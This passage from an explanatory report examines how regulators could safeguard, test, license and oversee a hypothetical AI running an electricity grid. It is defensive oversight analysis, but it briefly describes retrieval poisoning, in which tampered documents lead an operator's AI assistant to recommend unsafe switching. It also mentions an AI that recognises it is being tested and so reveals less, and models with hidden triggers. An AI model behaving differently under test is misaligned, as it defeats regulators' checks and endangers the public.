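Engineers and regulators would judge safeguards by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, because a fast detector is little use if the response is slow. Suppose a monitor detects a problem in 2 seconds, an engineer takes 40 seconds to confirm it and the equipment takes 5 seconds to respond. The total of 47 seconds is longer than the 27-second final cascade in Spain, so containment would have to be automatic for that kind of event.

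Restricting an AI to advice does not remove the danger. In one of Thapa and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker tampers with the documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired engineer under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A safeguard on the switching equipment would have to check orders from engineers as well as any from the AI.

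These safeguards would preserve some of the benefits of a superhuman AI and limit others. On ordinary days, the AI could still forecast demand, correct small imbalances and choose cheaper power stations, and a well-designed guard would seldom intervene. But the AI could run the grid only in ways that the fallback can handle. If the AI needs 500 megawatts of reserve and the fallback needs 1,500, the operator has to pay for 1,500 all the time.

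More of the benefit could be lost in emergencies. Suppose the fallback would lose the grid in 20 of 1,000 severe emergencies, while the AI would lose it in 0.1 if it met its developers' goal of 10⁻⁴ per emergency. If the guard hands control to the fallback in 100 typical emergencies, we would expect about 2 blackouts across the 1,000. That preserves 90 per cent of the AI's advantage but is twice the limit. If those 100 are instead hard emergencies that account for half of the fallback's failures, we would expect about 10 blackouts, and only half the advantage would remain. A more capable fallback would reduce the expected blackouts in both cases, but it would be more complicated and therefore harder to verify.

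## What regulators ask for and what they can check

Even a well-guarded grid AI would need a regulator's approval. Regulators have two main ways of deciding whether critical software is acceptable. They can prescribe development practices, such as independent code review and a test for every requirement, or they can ask for a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the finished system is safe. American nuclear regulators rely more on detailed rules and British ones more on safety cases, though both use some of each.

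An inspector can easily check whether a review took place, but the review may have missed a serious fault. A safety case argues directly that the system is safe, but it protects the public only if the assessor can find any weak step in the argument.

### Why an integrity level is not a measured failure rate

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's figures, including the failure-free record that existing software needs to qualify for each level with 95 per cent confidence.

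| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

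The records are for the strict end of each range. The grid AI's limit of one failure in 1,000 severe emergencies is on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. One blackout in 10,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 range.

Developers of new software have no such record. They work out which level the hazard requires and follow the practices that the standard recommends for that level. These practices probably reduce faults, but they do not measure how often the software fails. Suppose two teams follow the SIL 3 practices equally well. One team's program has no dangerous fault, while the other's has a fault that makes it fail once in 500 demands, more often than SIL 3 allows. Both teams can show complete documentation, and an auditor who reads only that documentation cannot tell which program has the fault.

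The aviation software standard DO-178C has levels with increasingly strict practices, but it states that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that anyone can measure a failure rate for software. They describe a program that works perfectly for 65,535 runs, then fails on the next one because a counter overflows. By the zero-failure rule, its clean record would have supported a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The example shows that a clean record can be misleading if the software's internal state changes over time. This problem is less serious for tests that use simulated emergencies, each starting from a realistic state, but engineers would have to include states that arise only after the grid AI has run for months.

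Regulators do not always accept good practice as sufficient. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refused to rely on it alone to prevent one fault from disabling all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA favoured dissimilar software written by separate teams, but its American counterpart, the FAA, disagreed. The evidence for dissimilar software is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written programs failed together more often than expected. Hatton later analysed the same data and still found that a majority vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as a single program.

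### Nuclear power

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators' joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, September 2024), sorts uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does without people. If an AI helps to design a safety system, a failure could be serious, but engineers have time to check its output. If an AI optimises the control or protection of a reactor, there may be no time to check, so either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must limit the damage. The grid AI would belong in this most demanding category.

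The regulators acknowledge that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The calculations in "How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs" give an upper limit on the probability of failure on demand only if the tests are representative, and there is no accepted way to show that for an AI. The regulators also think testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They would rather get confidence from the equipment around the AI, and they recommend the simplest technology that can do the job.

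They warn that a low-risk AI can also increase danger indirectly. An AI might recommend less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which then trips more often and shuts down the reactor each time. If these shutdowns rose from one to four a year, a protection system with a 10⁻⁴ probability of failure on demand would fail about once in 2,500 years instead of once in 10,000.

The paper does not forbid an AI with full authority, meaning one that acts without anyone approving its orders, or an AI that keeps learning in service. But it says that using AI would be "very challenging to justify" where the consequences of failure are very high, and that earlier confirmation of a learning system's performance can quickly become out of date. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others.

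The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has since brought regulators, operators and developers together to work through a hypothetical case. Its RegLab project runs from March 2025 to September 2027 (Sefta and Smeatham, 2025, *International Regulatory Sandbox*). NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes a workshop in Toronto where about 30 people discussed an AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data, and a mock safety case for it.

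The project's first report came out in April 2026. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a failure could have serious safety consequences, and they also wanted independent layers of defence. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) gives examples, such as using a physics model or fixed rules to confirm the AI's output. Participants also suggested tight limits to keep an AI within the conditions it was trained on.

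The participants were discussing a monitoring tool, so they did not settle whether an AI could control a reactor. Their discussion is still useful evidence of what regulators would ask for, because they wanted extra layers even for an AI that only monitors. They raised the issue when they considered using the tool's output to justify running a plant closer to its limits. The report recommends working groups on standards for verification and validation, which means those standards do not yet exist.

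### Aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI:

- At Level 0, the AI gathers or analyses information without any link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it assists a person.
- At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it operates with limited or no human intervention in real time.

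An air traffic AI with the same authority as the grid AI would be at Level 3, for which EASA has not proposed rules. EASA says its latest proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 from November 2025, responds to the EU's AI Act. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone industry blog 120magl, says the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to add the framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

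EASA began to explore Level 3 in draft guidance released in June 2026. EASA (2026) says the guidance covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and extends to reinforcement learning. Developers can stop the training before they install the system, so the guidance can cover reinforcement learning without permitting an AI to learn in flight. The consultation on the draft ended in August.

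Applicants need not wait for general rules. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* explains that EASA already applies its early guidance to some projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. Most of the uses the roadmap lists are modest, such as spotting other aircraft in camera images and finding debris on a runway, but it also lists detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft, which is closer to control.

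The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Developers can assess each version of a learned AI before release, while a learning AI would need assurance throughout its operation. The roadmap favours starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan rather than a rule, and gives no method for approving a learning system with full authority.

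Both agencies expect to rely on industry standards. A joint group from Europe's EUROCAE and America's SAE has been writing a development standard for aviation AI, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2024, EASA named the group's work as a source for its future guidance. The standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. Its first issue is for models trained before installation, so it would not provide a way to approve an AI that learns in service. The standard prescribes a development process, and the regulator would decide how much authority the AI has.

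### Industrial control and the EU's AI Act

Power stations, water works and factories use operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from Australia, Europe and elsewhere published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This non-binding guidance advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, test AI before connecting it and prepare a safe way to continue without it. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions, which would be a strong reason not to use a grid AI based on one. It does not ban models that change in service, but it asks operators to watch for worsening performance as conditions change.

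The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The grid AI would probably qualify because its failure would endanger people. There is some doubt, however, because an explanatory passage in the Act describes such components as ones the infrastructure can function without. An amending law has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

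The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make the system suitably accurate and robust. People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. The Act therefore allows an AI to act without a person approving each order, as long as human oversight is effective and proportionate to the risk. It would be hard to show that oversight of the grid AI meets this standard, because people may be poor supervisors, for the reasons given in "Judging decisions that experts cannot follow", and a grid has no harmless state in which to stop.

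The Act also allows a system to keep learning after it goes on sale, but the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Planned changes do not require a new assessment if the developer described them in advance and included them in the original one. For infrastructure, the developer generally carries out the original assessment itself, without an outside body.

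| Rules or guidance | Status in October 2026 | An AI with full authority | An AI that keeps learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators | Non-binding | Possible in principle, very hard to justify where failure would be severe | Possible in principle, but old evidence may not count |
| RegLab's nuclear report | First findings, project continues | Not examined | Not settled, but participants favoured tight boundaries |
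| EASA's rule proposal | Not yet law | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 | Consultation closed | Explored, not yet approved | No approval route yet |
| FAA roadmap | Non-binding plan | No approval route yet | Would need continuous assurance |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft at the end of 2025 | Left to the regulator | Outside its first issue |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Non-binding | Advises human responsibility for safety decisions | Not banned, needs monitoring |
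| EU AI Act | Law, duties due in December 2027 | Allowed with effective human oversight | Allowed with controls |

None of these documents gives a numerical test that the grid AI could pass to earn full authority, so a regulator would have to decide what evidence is enough.

### Licensing an AI like a human operator

Regulators could license the AI the way they license human operators. American reactor operators must complete practical training and pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test, which is held partly on a simulator. The licence lasts six years, during which operators are regularly retrained and tested. An operator who has spent too little time on shift must work under supervision before taking charge again.

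The argument for treating an AI the same way has four premises:

1. Nobody can read a human operator's mind and predict every decision, yet regulators license people to run reactors.
2. Examinations, simulators and supervised practice provide enough evidence to justify those licences.
3. The same results from an AI would be equally good evidence.
4. A licence can restrict what the holder may do, and the regulator can withdraw it.

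RegLab participants made the more limited suggestion that the nuclear industry's long experience of human decisions in control rooms could be a basis for setting expectations of an AI.

The third premise is the weakest. Suppose a trainee handles 20 simulated emergencies without a serious mistake. By the zero-failure rule, that record supports a pfd of only about 0.14. The examiners trust the trainee much more than this because they already know a lot about people. They know that someone who can explain why a pump failed will usually cope with a slightly different failure, and they know how tiredness and stress affect judgement. As CNSC, ONR and NRC note, human capabilities and weaknesses have been well established over decades.

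Examiners do not have this background when they interpret an AI's examination results. An examiner who judged KataGo from experience with human champions would not have expected it to lose to the ring attack.

Supporters of licensing can reply that an AI can take a much harder examination, with 3,000 simulated emergencies instead of 20, and that engineers can repeat each one with small changes. Examiners may also learn over time which results predict good service, as they did with people. The objection would weaken after several similar AIs had worked safely for decades, but it is strong for the first one. If the AI recognises that it is being tested, the examination may also reveal less than supervised practice under real conditions.

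Human operators also do not have to be nearly error-free to get a licence. Nuclear risk analysts commonly estimate that operators fail in between one in ten and one in 1,000 of the actions they need to take during an accident. Reactors are safe enough despite this because their automatic protection does not depend on the operators. An AI licensed on the same terms could work within independent safeguards but not replace them.

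Licensing an AI also differs from licensing a person because one licence could cover identical copies in 30 countries, all with the same weakness. Unlike an AI, a licensed operator can lose a career or face prosecution. The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person, partly because this can obscure who is responsible. An AI's licence would therefore need to name a company or official who answers for the AI's conduct.

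### What a regulator can check for itself

A regulator can only judge evidence it can obtain and understand. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test results they need, and which of these they can review directly. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) notes that nobody has properly documented who has skills in both nuclear engineering and AI. Verma and Williams want independent regulators to build these skills. Otherwise, regulators may have to depend on the developer's experts.

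The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of that dependence. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how a new flight control function worked, and that function contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had the legal power to request more information, but it needed to know what to request.

Checking a sample of the developer's results would not solve the problem. Suppose the developer of the grid AI reports that 3,000 tests passed, but three of them failed. If the regulator rechecks 300 at random, it has only about a 27 per cent chance of including any of the three. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would need to recheck about 1,900.

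The regulator would do better to test the AI on its own simulated emergencies, which the developer has never seen. This requires the exact version of the AI that will run the grid, enough computers and a simulator that does not come from the developer. The regulator also needs a way to confirm that the version in the control room is the one it tested, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. An AI that the developer hosts remotely and can change at any time would not be suitable.

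Access to the AI's internal signals and training records would help regulators with hidden triggers and the other problems described in "Systems that behave differently when tested". A developer may resist giving that access because the weights are valuable and could leak. An independent laboratory that answers to the regulator could hold the weights under strict security, but few people have the skills to examine them.

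According to Nuclear News, RegLab participants thought that live plant data could help regulators as well as operators, but worried that it might change who is legally responsible. If a regulator watched the grid AI make decisions and did not object, the operator might claim that the regulator had accepted them.

### AI-written applications and faster approval

Regulators and applicants have begun to use AI themselves. The US Department of Energy reports that AI turned a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* describes the experiment, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took part. Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said the agency's experts always validate AI tools' output.

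Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, criticise this use of AI as part of a wider effort to hurry nuclear approvals. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about why a plant is safe, compare designs and explain the result, and that having a language model write the documents does not serve this purpose. Even a very small mistake in a licensing document could have severe consequences. They also object to political pressure on nuclear regulators, including a May 2025 order by the US president that they say reduces the NRC's independence. In their view, the AI industry's demand for electricity is pushing governments to weaken established safety principles without good evidence.

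Their objection to AI-written documents is strongest when the writing replaces the reasoning. In the Department of Energy's experiment, the AI converted an existing safety analysis into another form, so much of the reasoning may already have been done. The experiment shows that AI can save drafting time, but FedScoop gives no error rate, and faster drafting does not speed up the regulator's review. If the applicant and the regulator used the same model, it might miss in review a mistake it had made in drafting, which would be another common-cause failure.

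Fast approval can benefit the public as well as the AI industry, because if the new system is safer than the old one, waiting exposes people to more risk. EASA notes that some uses of AI improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. Suppose a country's human operators lose the whole grid once in 150 years on average, while a good AI would do so once in 10,000 years and a bad one once in 20. Approving the AI immediately would reduce the expected number of blackouts if the chance that it is bad were below about 13 per cent.

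This calculation supports approving an AI without proof that it meets the strict limit. But the decision then depends heavily on the regulator's estimate of that 13 per cent, and a regulator that is short of staff or under political pressure is poorly placed to make it. The regulator can also usually postpone the decision. A year of further tests might greatly reduce the chance of approving a bad AI, and would add only about one chance in 150 of a blackout under human control.

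### Extending and withdrawing authority

A regulator can limit the damage from a mistake by granting authority in stages. The grid AI might begin with shadow operation, then give advice, then adjust power stations by itself, and only later switch lines or disconnect districts. Before each stage, the regulator would state what evidence permits the next one and what would return the AI to an earlier one. For example, the regulator might withdraw the right to switch lines if the runtime guard blocked more than five orders in a month.

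Ordinary operation would produce too few severe emergencies to justify the last stage, as "How much failure-free testing a safety claim needs" explained. The regulator would have to base its decision about that stage on other evidence, or leave some powers with people permanently.

Updates complicate the scheme. If every update restarted the two years of shadow operation, an AI that changed once a year would never leave that stage. Letting the AI keep its authority after every update could give full control to a version with little evidence behind it. The regulator could allow small changes once the AI passes a new set of simulated emergencies, and require a return to an earlier stage after retraining. Somebody independent of the developer would have to decide which changes are small.

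Withdrawal also has to remain possible in practice. If the grid operator cut its control staff from 60 engineers to 15 after five successful years, the regulator would still have the authority to suspend the AI, but too few people would remain to run the grid without it. The licence could require the operator to keep enough staff who practise regularly and can take over.

Incident reports would help regulators decide when to use this power. Under the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that engineers fixed within a day might not count as irreversible, but it could still be reportable if people died or were seriously harmed.

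Regulators who relied only on reports of serious harm would learn of problems too late and too rarely. They would learn more from reports of blocked orders, unexpected handovers and simulator errors, especially if countries with similar AIs shared these reports. Verma and Williams propose a global observatory for AI in the nuclear sector, where present uses are poorly documented. Such an observatory could notice the same fault in three countries, when each national regulator might otherwise dismiss it as a single odd event.

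### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Some risk would remain after all of this, and engineers alone cannot decide whether it is acceptable. Guerra and Khlaaf trace this point to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped found risk analysis in the 1960s. Starr separated questions that science can answer, such as how likely an accident is, from questions of public policy, such as how much risk a society will tolerate.

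Engineers can estimate whether the grid AI meets its limit of one blackout in 10,000 years, but they have no special authority to choose 10,000 instead of 1,000. The looser limit might make electricity cheaper, which would benefit nearly everyone a little, but it would also allow more blackouts, and a long one could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

A developer has a financial interest in a looser limit, and a regulator may prefer a strict one because the public will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delay. An elected government or parliament therefore has a better claim to set the limit, after hearing from the people most at risk. The regulator would report how strong the evidence is that the AI meets the limit. If the evidence was too weak, the government could refuse the AI, restrict its authority or openly accept a looser limit.
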